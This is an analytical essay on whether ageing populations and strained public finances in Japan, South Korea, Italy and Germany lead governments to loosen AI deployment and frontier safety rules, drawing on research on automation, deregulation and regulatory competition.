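# How ageing populations and strained public finances affect governments' willingness to regulate AI

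## Ageing, public debt and the rules on AI

Populations in most rich countries are ageing because people are living longer and having fewer children. This raises government spending on pensions, health care and long-term care, and leaves fewer workers to fund it. Many governments hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will ease the strain by raising output per worker. They are also writing laws to limit the harm that AI can do, and those laws require firms to spend time and money on testing, record-keeping and human review.

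Japan, South Korea, Italy and Germany are short of workers or face rising pension, health or interest costs, and their leaders present AI as a source of productivity. One explanation is that this pressure leads such governments to loosen their AI rules in pursuit of growth. Other explanations give more weight to the fear of losing firms and investment to rival countries, or to voters, regulators and legal tradition. Choosing among them requires some knowledge of public finance, because ageing and debt affect the four countries differently, and of the rules, because a government can loosen one kind while tightening another.

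### How ageing strains a state

Most public pension systems are pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's pensioners. The key figure in such a system is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over per 100 people of working age. Across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that counts working age as 20 to 64, the ratio rose from 21 in 1994 to 33 in 2024. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* projects that it will reach 55 in 2054. If everyone of working age had a job and a pension were worth half the average wage, each worker would have to give up 16.5 per cent of pay to fund pensions at a ratio of 33, and 27.5 per cent at a ratio of 55. A government unwilling to take that much from workers can cut pensions, raise the retirement age, use other taxes or borrow.

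Spending on health and long-term care also rises as populations age, since old people need more of both. This has gone furthest in Japan. In *Survey of Demographics, Family, and Fiscal Sustainability in Japan*, Kitao and Yamada (2026) describe how the main cause of the country's deficits changed. In the 1990s the government borrowed mainly for public works and other stimulus after a property and share bubble burst. From the early 2000s the main cause was social insurance, as the number of pensioners grew and the number of contributors fell.

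Ageing also slows the economy that must fund these costs. The OECD expects the working-age population to shrink over the next four decades by more than 30 per cent in Japan and by more than 35 per cent in Italy and South Korea. In a release reposted by Pension Policy International, it estimated that a smaller workforce would reduce GDP per head by 14 per cent on average across its members by 2060. Countries can offset part of the loss by drawing more people into work. In Japan, income per head has grown faster since 2012 because large numbers of women and older people took jobs, according to Adalet McGowan and Yoshioka in the OECD's economic survey of the country. Once most people who can work do so, further growth has to come from output per hour. In Japan, growth in output per hour fell from 1.2 per cent a year in 2000–08 to 0.3 per cent in 2019–24. AI has an obvious appeal in such a country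 because it promises to do some of the work of missing employees.

### The debt equation

When a state spends more than it collects, it borrows the difference. Whether the debt then becomes dangerous depends on how fast it grows compared with the economy, and economists track this with one equation:

Δd = (r − g) × d − pb

Here d is the debt ratio, or government debt as a share of GDP, and Δd is its change over a year. The average interest rate on existing government debt is r, and the growth rate of GDP is g. Both r and g must include inflation, or both must exclude it. The primary balance, pb, is government revenue minus spending other than interest, also as a share of GDP. A surplus is positive and lowers the debt ratio.

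Over a year, interest multiplies the old debt by 1 + r while growth multiplies GDP by 1 + g, so the old debt ratio d becomes d × (1 + r) / (1 + g), or about d + (r − g) × d when the rates are small. Subtracting the primary surplus gives the new ratio. If r is below g, a government can run a modest primary deficit for years and still see its debt ratio fall, but if r is above g, it needs a primary surplus just to keep the ratio from rising.

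Ageing lowers growth (g), because fewer people work, and the primary balance (pb), because spending rises while contributions shrink. Its effect on the interest rate on public debt (r) is less clear. Workers who save for a long retirement lend to their government at low rates, and Japanese banks, insurers and pension funds have held their government's bonds through decades of rising debt. But Hoshi and Ito (2014), whose work Kitao and Yamada review, warn that domestic savings cannot absorb new bonds at that pace indefinitely.

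Interest costs also lag behind market rates, since r changes only as old bonds mature and the government replaces them at current rates. The average Japanese government bond has 8.6 years to run. The present rise in rates therefore matters even for governments whose interest bills still look small. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) recorded a renewed rise in government bond yields after war broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026. As a result, governments need "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt", according to Rodrigo Valdes, who directs the fund's fiscal department, in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026).

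### Four countries under different kinds of pressure

The dependency ratios in the table come from the OECD, and the fiscal figures come from the IMF's April 2026 projections. The fertility rates are national authorities' figures for 2024. Net interest is the difference between the IMF's figures for the primary and overall balances.

| | Japan | South Korea | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
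| Old-age dependency ratio, 2024 | 54.9 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 39.8 |
| Old-age dependency ratio, 2054 (projected) | 80.0 | 84.5 | 76.6 | 59.7 |
| Births per woman, 2024 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Gross public debt, 2026 (% of GDP) | 204.4 | 54.4 | 138.4 | 64.6 |
| Gross public debt, 2031 (% of GDP, projected) | 192.8 | 63.1 | 136.1 | 73.7 |
| Net interest, 2026 (% of GDP) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
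| Net interest, 2031 (% of GDP, projected) | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Interest rate minus growth rate, 2026–31 (percentage points) | −1.5 | −2.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Extra pension and health spending, 2025–50 (present value, % of GDP) | 66.3 | 96.9 | 34.8 | 40.4 |

Italy has the tightest budget today. Its interest rate exceeds its growth rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so with debt at 138 per cent of GDP it needs a primary surplus of about 0.4 per cent of GDP to keep the debt ratio level. The IMF expects primary surpluses of 0.8 per cent in 2026 and 1.6 per cent in 2031, when interest will still take more than 4 per cent of GDP. Italy's pension and health spending should rise by less than that of the other three, but this measure counts only the increase, and Italy already spends heavily on pensions.

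Japan has far more debt than Italy but pays far less interest. Because its growth rate is 1.5 points above its interest rate, it can run a primary deficit of about 3 per cent of GDP before its debt ratio starts to rise, and the IMF expects deficits of around 2 per cent. But if Japan faced Italy's gap between interest and growth, it would need a primary surplus of 0.6 per cent to keep the ratio from rising, a swing of nearly 4 per cent of GDP. The IMF noted in April that yields on Japanese government bonds had already reached record highs. Adalet McGowan and Yoshioka project that on current policies the ratio will start to climb again in the mid-2030s and reach about 217 per cent by 2050.

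Measures of Japan's public debt vary with what they include. The IMF has just changed its definition of Japan's gross debt, so the figure is not comparable with those in earlier editions. Subtracting the government's financial assets lowers the IMF's figure for 2026 to 134 per cent of GDP, close to Italy's 129. Chien and colleagues, whose work Kitao and Yamada discuss, go further by combining the accounts of the government, the public pension funds and the central bank, which holds a large share of the bonds. Their figure for mid-2024 is 77.6 per cent.

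South Korea has the most fiscal space, meaning room to spend or borrow more without endangering its ability to service its debt. It was the tenth-youngest country in the OECD in 2024, but the UN projects that it will be the oldest by 2084. Two IMF economists, Rahul Anand and Hoda Selim, estimate in *As Korea Ages, Fiscal Reforms Can Help Safeguard Government Finances* (Inter Press Service) that without reform its debt could reach 90 to 130 per cent of GDP by 2050. They name AI adoption among the changes that could sustain growth, but add that debt could pass 100 per cent even with such changes.

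Germany faces a smaller rise in ageing costs than South Korea, though people often describe both as countries with modest debt and steep ageing costs. Germany's dependency ratio should rise by 20 points in thirty years, against 55 in South Korea, and the EU's statistical office expects an even smaller rise for Germany than the UN figures in the table imply. The IMF's estimate of extra pension and health spending in Germany is less than half its estimate for South Korea, and part of it reflects the general tendency of health costs to grow faster than the economy, which has little to do with age. The reason German debt is rising is the government's decision in March 2025 to loosen its constitutional borrowing limit, rather than ageing. The IMF assumes that the government will use most of the extra borrowing room, with defence and infrastructure spending rising gradually. Germany has more choice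 over how much it borrows than Italy does.

These differences affect how much each treasury stands to gain from growth. In the equation, g multiplies the debt ratio, so an extra half point of growth lowers the ratio by about 1 point a year in Japan and 0.7 in Italy, but by only 0.3 in Germany and South Korea, not counting any extra tax revenue. If debt drove AI policy, one would expect Japan and Italy to be the keenest to deregulate. Even there, faster growth can do only so much to reduce debt. İmrohoroğlu and Sudo (2011) estimated that for Japan to grow out of its debt, total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) would have to rise by 6 per cent a year for a decade, a rate they called "extremely unrealistic". The OECD's plan for Japan would improve the budget by nearly 4 per cent of GDP, with 3 points coming from raising the consumption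 tax to 18 per cent.

### Two kinds of AI rules

Deployment rules are legal requirements for using AI in products, workplaces and services, such as testing, labelling and human review. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have to check its data for bias and make sure that a person can overrule the ranking. Frontier safety rules legally require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess, limit and report severe risks. A developer might have to test whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and tell a regulator about serious incidents after release.

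Deployment rules apply in every country to the hospitals, banks, factories and employers where an ageing society hopes to save labour. Frontier safety rules apply to a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese. A government that wants its own firms to adopt AI quickly therefore has a much stronger motive to loosen deployment rules than to loosen frontier safety rules.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, applies directly in Germany and Italy. As adopted, it sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses outright, among them social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. A longer list of high-risk uses is legal under conditions. It covers hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products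 such as medical devices and lifts. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, design for human oversight, and show that they comply before they sell. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Their developers must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Fines run up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3 per cent for most other breaches. In 2026 the EU delayed and narrowed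 parts of the Act through amendments known as the AI omnibus. Germany pressed to exempt industrial AI while the amendments were being negotiated. Japan and South Korea have their own AI laws.

### How a government relaxes oversight

The most visible way to loosen AI rules is repeal, in which parliament removes a duty. Governments more often choose delay, either by postponing the date a duty starts or by granting a grace period, which suspends penalties or investigations for a time after the law takes effect. A delay alone doesn't show whether a government is waiting for technical standards that firms need in order to comply or hoping that the duty never takes effect. Governments can also keep a duty but exempt some firms from it, by sector, by company size or by narrowing the definition of high-risk. For exempt firms, the effect is the same as repeal.

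Weak penalties undermine regulation less visibly. If a fine costs less than compliance, firms can pay it instead of following the rule. Some governments impose no fines and rely on soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that they expect firms to follow but do not enforce with penalties. A country that starts from soft law has little to relax, so its record will look steadier than that of a country that passed strict rules and then loosened them, even if the first country constrains firms less.

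Lastly, a government can leave the law unchanged but give the regulator too little money or too few staff to apply it. Comparing statutes does not reveal this. This is also the only way strained finances can weaken oversight without any decision about AI. For example, a finance ministry that freezes hiring across the civil service leaves the AI regulator short of engineers.

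## The view that ageing and debt push governments to loosen AI rules

The view that ageing and debt push governments to loosen AI rules rests on four premises. When workers are scarce, firms gain more from machines that can do their work. People also worry less about losing their jobs to machines. Economic growth, if it comes, spares a government from raising taxes or cutting pensions, both of which lose votes. And governments in economic or fiscal trouble are more willing to deregulate than other governments. If all this is right, the government of a country with many pensioners, few workers and heavy debts will want workplaces to adopt AI quickly, and will see rules that slow adoption as economically costly. Each premise has some supporting evidence, but almost none of it comes from studies of AI.

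### Scarce workers and the return to automation

The best evidence concerns factory robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, start from the observation that people under about 55 do most of the manual work in industry, while older workers move into supporting tasks. In their model a firm gives a task to a machine when

W / A > P

where W is the wage of the younger and middle-aged workers, A is how much one of them produces compared with a machine, and P is the cost of renting the machine. As a population ages these workers become scarce, W rises, and more tasks pass the test.

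Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this using data on industrial robots in 60 countries. They compared growth in the number of robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014 with the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included years after 2014 because robots last about 12 years, so firms that buy them have to consider the workforce of the next decade. In their main estimate, an extra 20 percentage points on the ageing measure, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over the whole period, that adds up to three more robots per thousand workers, or half the difference in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption across the sample.

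Automation could in principle cause ageing, for instance if young migrants avoid countries where robots have taken the jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, before robots could have influenced family size. Their regression coefficient for the effect of ageing on robot adoption changed little, from 0.73 to 0.78. The result also did not depend on South Korea, which was ageing fastest and installing the most robots.

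It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Ageing had no effect on the adoption of computers, or of machine tools that need an operator, so the finding is about a shortage of production workers. It applies to AI that steers a robot arm or inspects welds. It applies less well to software that drafts letters or screens loan applications, because older workers do the supporting tasks in the model, and an ageing country has relatively more older workers. The robot data also exclude Japan, the oldest of the four countries, because its statistics changed the definition of a robot in 2000. In The Korea Times' *Can AI save aging East Asian economies?* (2026), analysts argue that demographic pressure is now speeding up investment in AI as well as robots in China, South Korea and Japan. That is a reasonable guess, but there is much less evidence for it than for the robot estimates.

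Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied firms, not governments. Their work adds a motive for lobbying to the pressure explanation, because manufacturers in an ageing country lose more for each month that a rule keeps a useful machine out of the factory.

### Job loss where workers are scarce

Workers who expect AI to replace them have good reason to support rules on its use, such as human review or consultation before an employer installs it. Fewer will press for such rules if they expect to find another job easily.

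In *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) argue that East Asian governments treat AI as a way to spread scarce labour across more work, because employers struggle to find workers and immigration is politically difficult. They call this a "labor allocation problem", as opposed to a displacement problem, and compare the AI plans of South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore with an American debate that centres on AI displacing workers.

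Their evidence comes from government strategies, which record officials' hopes and may not reflect workers' fears. Even these strategies include plans for possible job losses. South Korea's 2026 action plan provides for compensation when people lose jobs to AI, and the Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan include an early-warning system for AI's effects on employment. Labour shortages are also uneven. Universities in the region have produced ever more graduates, while demand for workers has stayed strong in services, skilled trades, manufacturing and farming. A country can therefore be short of carers and welders while its office workers worry about AI, which is currently much better at office work than at lifting patients. Job fears may be strongest in the occupations whose work AI can already do.

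### Taxes, pensions and votes

There is decent evidence that tax rises lose votes, which partly supports the claim that growth loses a government fewer votes than tax rises or pension cuts. *Austerity and elections* (Alesina, Ciminelli and colleagues, 2024) examined budget-tightening packages in advanced economies and found that governing parties lost significant electoral support when the packages consisted mostly of tax rises. The losses were larger for parties that had campaigned on a free-market programme. Spending cuts hurt parties that had not promised smaller government, and might even help those that had.

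The political scientist Giuliani found that in normal times voters were fiscally responsible and did not punish governments for austerity. During the Great Recession, however, austerity reduced support for incumbents beyond what they had already lost because of the bad economy. This happened when many people shared the burden, when outside lenders imposed conditions, and when the adjustment relied on tax increases. A higher consumption tax in Japan would also spread the burden across many people.

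Measures meant to raise growth also carry political risks. Alesina and Furceri (2020) studied the electoral effects of liberalising finance, trade, product markets and labour markets. Voters penalised governments for these reforms during contractions and often rewarded them during expansions, apparently because they judged reforms by the state of the economy at the time and ignored the years reforms take to work. A government that deregulates because its economy is weak therefore risks losing votes.

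AI rules may be an exception, because few voters would notice the change. Someone who loses part of a pension knows the amount and the minister responsible, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an untested program will seldom learn that a rule might have prevented it. Governments can therefore loosen AI rules with little political risk, at least until a failure reaches the news.

Growth from automation is also an imperfect substitute for taxes. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in industries best suited to automation, ageing raised output per worker but reduced the share of income that went to labour. Pay-as-you-go pensions draw mainly on wages, so governments may collect less from such growth than GDP figures suggest. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang warn that AI cannot make up for the income tax lost as the workforce shrinks.

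### Fiscal trouble and deregulation

The idea that trouble brings reform grew out of research on why governments put off measures that nearly everyone accepts as necessary. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, set out the standard model, known as a war of attrition. Two groups, say workers and pensioners, agree that the deficit has to close but disagree over who should pay, and whichever gives in first pays more than half. Each knows how much delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts the other. A group holds out for as long as

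h × (U₁ − U₂) > c

where h is the chance that the other side gives in during the next moment, U₁ and U₂ are the group's lifetime welfare if it wins or loses, and c is the cost to it of another moment of delay. The group that suffers most from waiting concedes first. Drazen and Grilli (1993) showed that a crisis can end the contest sooner by raising c, and that the country may even be better off for having had the crisis.

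Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found that governments were more likely to stop large deficits and high inflation in times of crisis, especially if they had strong majorities or had just been elected. But closing a deficit usually means raising taxes or cutting spending, which governments are trying to avoid, according to the pressure explanation. In the model, anything that makes delay more bearable can postpone the settlement, as some foreign aid does. Hopes of AI-led growth could have the same effect. This suggests that a government will rely on AI most while its budget problem is serious but not yet acute.

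Removing regulation is a different kind of reform, and the evidence on it is mixed. Duval, Furceri and Miethe (2018), in *The Needle in the Haystack*, recorded major liberalising reforms in 26 advanced economies between 1970 and 2013. The reforms covered network industries such as telecoms and airlines, job protection for temporary and for permanent staff, and unemployment benefits. Theorists have proposed dozens of causes of such reforms and disagree about which matter, so the researchers ran a very large number of statistical models with different combinations of up to 26 variables and gave more weight to the models that fitted better. A variable's inclusion probability is the total weight of the models that contain it. Each variable started at about 0.154, so a higher figure means the data strengthened the case for it.

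| Inclusion probability | Network industries | Temporary contracts | Permanent contracts | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.184 | 0.071 | 0.839 | 0.125 |
| Deep recession | 0.037 | 0.924 | 0.086 | 0.031 |
| Financial crisis | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Government debt | 0.293 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| Old-age dependency | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Same reform in other countries | 0.998 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

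Bad economic conditions matter most for job protection. A 10-point rise in unemployment was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major loosening for permanent staff, which averages around 4 per cent. Debt matters only for network industries, where an extra 100 points of debt relative to GDP was associated with a chance of reform about 4.6 points higher, on an average of 5 per cent. The gap in debt between Italy and South Korea today, 84 points of GDP, would correspond to a difference of nearly 4 points. That is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Ageing is more weakly linked to reform of network industries and temporary contracts. Duval and colleagues suggest that retirees gain from lower prices and do not bear the job insecurity. They also cite work arguing that ageing makes pension reform harder, so an old country might find deregulation easier.

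Duval and colleagues present these findings only as correlations. Network industries are the field where debt and ageing are both correlated with reform, but the strongest correlate there, by far, is that other countries have recently made the same reforms.

Financial crises appear to do little to promote liberalisation. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, followed 70 countries from 1973 to 2006 and compared the five years from the start of each crisis with other periods. They used seven indices of liberalisation, including one for trade, one for banking, and one for telecoms and electricity combined. In democracies, none of the indices changed significantly. In autocracies, several fell, apparently because rulers protected powerful interests to stay in office. The apparent conflict with Duval and colleagues arises because the two studies mostly measure different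 things. Where they overlap, on financial crises in democracies, the low figures in the table's third row agree with Gokmen and colleagues.

Strained budgets can also hold reform back. A government that is cutting spending is less able to compensate the people who lose from a reform, and it has already used up goodwill. Earlier work by Duval, which the 2018 paper reviews, found that OECD countries with sound public finances were more likely to reform. *The Political Economy of Structural Reform*, an OECD study of 21 countries, also lists budgetary conditions and economic crises among the influences on reform.

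The premises also fit together imperfectly. High unemployment is among the best predictors of deregulation in Duval and colleagues' data, and it has pushed governments to loosen job protection more reliably than any other condition. But the arguments about automation and job fears assume a shortage of workers, which usually means low unemployment. If fiscal trouble matters for AI rules, it has to work through debt, for which there is less evidence.

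### From wanting AI to relaxing safety

If all four premises hold, they would explain why a government wants more AI in its hospitals, factories and offices. It doesn't follow that the government wants less safety, and this step is the weakest part of the argument.

The argument that ageing and debt push governments to loosen AI rules is weakest for frontier safety rules, because the labour savings arise among employers who use AI, not among the developers these rules bind. A care home that buys note-taking software has no part in the developer's tests for biological-weapons risk, and is unlikely to notice their effect on the price. A government can sensibly want AI in every care home and strict duties on the handful of companies that build the most capable models. It might be less willing to impose those duties if it hopes to grow a frontier developer of its own or fears that foreign developers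 will withhold their models, but these are worries about competition with other countries, which a young country with no debt could share.

Ageing gives governments a reason to loosen rules on deploying AI, but the strength of that reason depends on the rule. With a compliance cost k added to Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition, a firm automates when W / A > P + k, meaning that a worker costs more than the machine and compliance together for the same output. If the machine costs 40, compliance costs 5 and the worker costs 44, the firm keeps the worker, and the rule blocks a saving of 4. If ageing raises the cost of the worker to 50, the firm automates despite the rule and still saves 5. A moderate compliance cost therefore stops fewer projects as labour becomes scarcer, although more firms end up paying it. Under a ban or a long delay, the firm loses the whole saving, which ageing has raised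 from 4 to 10. An ageing country thus has a strong reason to object to rules that keep useful systems off the market, and a weaker one to object to testing and record-keeping.

Protective rules and automation can also go together. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robots in countries with stronger labour institutions, such as union bargaining and employment protection, presumably because these raise the cost of labour. AI rules instead raise the cost of the technology, so the comparison is loose. Still, the finding suggests that countries don't have to remove protections before firms will automate. Testing may also speed up adoption where buyers are cautious, since a hospital will more readily buy a diagnostic system that someone has checked.

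Governments can also promote AI without loosening rules. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang describe training centres, skill standards, subsidised courses and job redesign, and they report no case of a government relaxing a safety rule to fill vacancies. Supporters of the pressure explanation have a good reply: training and subsidies cost money, while loosening a rule costs the treasury nothing this year. A government with little fiscal space may therefore loosen rules because it has no other option. On this view, governments want AI because their populations are ageing, and how they pursue it depends on their debt. South Korea, which could afford to pay for adoption, would be less tempted to deregulate than Italy.

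Another reply is that promoting AI can crowd out oversight even if no government wants less safety. Officials' attention, engineers willing to work for civil-service pay and a minister's political capital are all limited. If a cabinet makes AI the centre of its growth plan, the best staff will work on promotion, and parliament will spend its time on investment bills. A minister who has promised that AI will relieve the shortage of nurses will not welcome a regulator who takes a nursing product off the market. The signs of this are late guidance, vacant posts and investigations that never start. Strained budgets make the problem worse. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang expect the loss of income tax to limit the state's capacity to run the systems it is now designing.

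Crowding out matters because it could also affect frontier safety rules, which ageing gives governments no direct reason to relax. But supervising a few developers takes far fewer people than inspecting every employer that uses AI, so a government that cared about severe risks could protect that work even if budgets were tight. The same staff may also work on both promotion and oversight, for example if engineers hired to promote AI learn enough to evaluate it. Almost any understaffed regulator would fit the theory, so better evidence would be whether spending on promotion grew while spending on oversight stood still, and whether AI regulators fared worse than others under the same budget.

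### Three predictions

If ageing and debt push governments to loosen AI rules, the countries under the most pressure should loosen them the most. Of the four countries compared here, Japan and Italy have the most debt, and South Korea faces the most future ageing. Germany ranks near the bottom on both measures, so its push to exempt industrial AI does not fit this explanation well, unless current shortages of skilled workers matter more than projected ageing. A ranking of four countries, two of them under the same EU law, cannot settle whether the explanation is right.

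If this view is right, officials should also cite ageing or budgets when they loosen AI rules. General AI strategies are poor evidence of this, because governments mention their shrinking workforces whenever they promote technology. The explanatory notes, impact assessments and debates that accompany a particular delay or exemption are better evidence, but they can still mislead. Officials may cite ageing as a respectable reason for a concession that industry wanted anyway, and a finance minister worried about bond markets may prefer not to mention debt.

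The third prediction is that governments will loosen rules most in sectors short of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern with robots, which ageing brought in greater numbers to the industries that relied most on younger and middle-aged workers. If the view is right, nursing, home care, construction and local transport will receive exemptions before credit scoring or general-purpose models do. This is the most telling of the three tests, because a government that fears foreign rivals would start with exporters and AI developers. Care homes do not compete with care homes abroad, so relief for them would point to ageing as the reason. Manufacturing is both short of workers and exposed to foreign competition, so an exemption there would fit either explanation.

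## The view that competition between countries loosens AI rules

A government with a young population and a balanced budget might still loosen its AI rules if it feared losing firms, investment or new products to other countries. This explanation rests on a seventy-year-old body of theory about governments that set different rules for people or businesses who can choose where to go. Economists and lawyers have used it to argue variously that competition improves rules, worsens them, or spreads the strictest ones abroad. The outcome depends mostly on who can move, who bears the harm and who controls access to the largest market.

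### Choosing between governments

The hopeful account of competition between governments begins with Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout asked how a government can learn which public services people want when everyone has a reason to understate their wishes and let others pay. He answered that people show what they want by moving, as shoppers do by buying. A family that cares about schools settles where school spending is high, and a golfer picks a town with a municipal course. Towns then fill up with people who like the services they provide.

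Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so they need no local job. He also assumed that one town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours, and that each town has a best size and tries to attract residents when it is below that size. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, found that a rigorous version of the theory holds only under assumptions that make public services essentially private goods. In more general cases, an equilibrium may not exist or may be inefficient.

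Tiebout's theory also fits AI rules badly because it assumes that the people who move between towns are the ones who use the services. When a firm leaves a country because of its AI rules, the patients and job applicants the rules protect stay behind. The firm's departure is evidence of how much the rules cost it, but not of whether residents think the rules are worth having.

The more pessimistic version of this view came from American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by offering law that suited managers at the expense of shareholders, and that other states were following it in a "race to the bottom". Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors pay less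 for shares in a company whose managers can enrich themselves. This gives managers who need to raise money a reason to choose law that shareholders value, so competition between states may improve the law for shareholders.

Kahan (2023) notes in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* that prominent scholars in both camps accept that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from takeovers, even when those rules lower the company's value. Winter's reply works only where a price reflects the harm. Share prices can reflect harm to shareholders, but no price falls when a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns of it. Competition would improve AI rules in the way Winter describes only if customers, insurers or courts made firms pay for the risk.

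Governments also compete over taxes. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, modelled local governments that pay for services by taxing capital that can move, and found that they provide too few services. For example, a town that taxes capital worth 1,000 at 10 per cent collects 100. Raising the rate to 11 per cent would bring in another 10 if all the capital stayed, but only 6.7 if 30 of it moved to neighbouring towns. The neighbours would collect an extra 3, but the town ignores their gain when it sets its rate. Each town therefore sees a smaller gain from raising its rate than the towns would receive together, so they all tax too little.

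An ageing country short of money has a reason to raise taxes on capital as well as a reason to cut them, since a higher rate brings in more from whatever capital stays. It has no such reason to keep strict AI rules, which bring in no revenue.

### How strict rules spread

Competition can also push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cars that met the limits so they could sell in California, and then had little reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Other American states adopted them.

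Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a similar "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread beyond Europe. This can happen de facto, when companies sell the EU version of a product everywhere because a second version would cost more, or de jure, when other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's work to the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act. A de facto effect becomes more likely when

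- the market is large and multinational firms serve it,
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere,
- its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce good rules,
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes products dearer or worse, and
- making two versions is expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act to have both de facto and de jure effects abroad. They thought a de facto effect was most likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software and some biometric systems. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

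The forecast predates the AI omnibus, which loosens the EU rules that could spread to other countries. But the mechanism still limits how much a country can gain by adopting looser rules. A Korean firm selling a medical device in Germany must meet EU requirements whatever the law at home, so lighter Korean rules save it money only on devices it doesn't sell in Europe.

### What studies of regulatory races found

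Most of the evidence suggests that regulatory races are uncommon. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour law, environmental protection, company law, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions hold only rarely. Far more often, politics inside each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of rules that resembles Tiebout's sorting. Where rules do converge, the usual cause is deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

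Competition to loosen rules should be easiest to find in company law, because a company can change its legal home by a shareholder vote without moving its operations. Yet Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, found that no US state except Delaware stood to gain much revenue from incorporations or made significant efforts to attract them. Nevada has since become a partial exception. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax, the yearly fee for being incorporated there, from $85 to $11,100. It now attracts 6 to 7 per cent of the firms that incorporate outside their home state, some of them in search of very lax law. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that Delaware worried more about the federal government, which can take over an issue, than about other states.

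Whether states are racing to the top or to the bottom remains in dispute. Kahan reports that share prices rose by about 1 per cent when companies announced a move to another state's law, which fits a race to the top. But shareholders have to approve such moves, so harmful ones may never reach an announcement. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, used decisions from 1995 to 2013 and found that most firms disliked laws that shield managers, and that small firms accounted for Nevada's rise. On the other side, *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) documents states that have removed directors' duties to obey the law, which lawyers had thought every state imposed.

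A few corporate departures can be enough to move a government, as Delaware's recent experience shows. In January 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit* tracked changes in the state of incorporation among listed companies worth more than $250 million. It found that Delaware gained a net four in 2022 and 2023 and lost a net eleven in the following eighteen months. Ten of the sixteen companies that left had a controlling shareholder. In March 2025 the state passed a law clarifying the rules on deals that involve directors and controlling shareholders, and at least one company then dropped its plan to leave. Departures continued, and Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted another twelve in its latest update, which runs to mid-2026. Yet Delaware still attracts far more incorporations than it loses, according to Oxford Law Blogs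 (2026). A government that depends on mobile firms for revenue may respond to the fear of an exodus long before one happens.

In environmental law, the legal scholar Swire argued that competition among American states would fail in significant ways if the federal government repealed its minimum standards, which it has not done. Studies of existing differences in rules give less cause for concern. A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technology.

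Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conclusion on labour standards only partly fits the figures from Duval and colleagues, in which reforms abroad went with looser rules on temporary contracts but not on permanent ones. This link need not mean that countries were competing to loosen their rules. It was strongest in network industries, and power grids and telephone networks cannot move abroad. Governments that liberalised them after others did were probably imitating one another or carrying out joint commitments such as EU directives. A government that loosens AI rules after its neighbours do may be doing the same.

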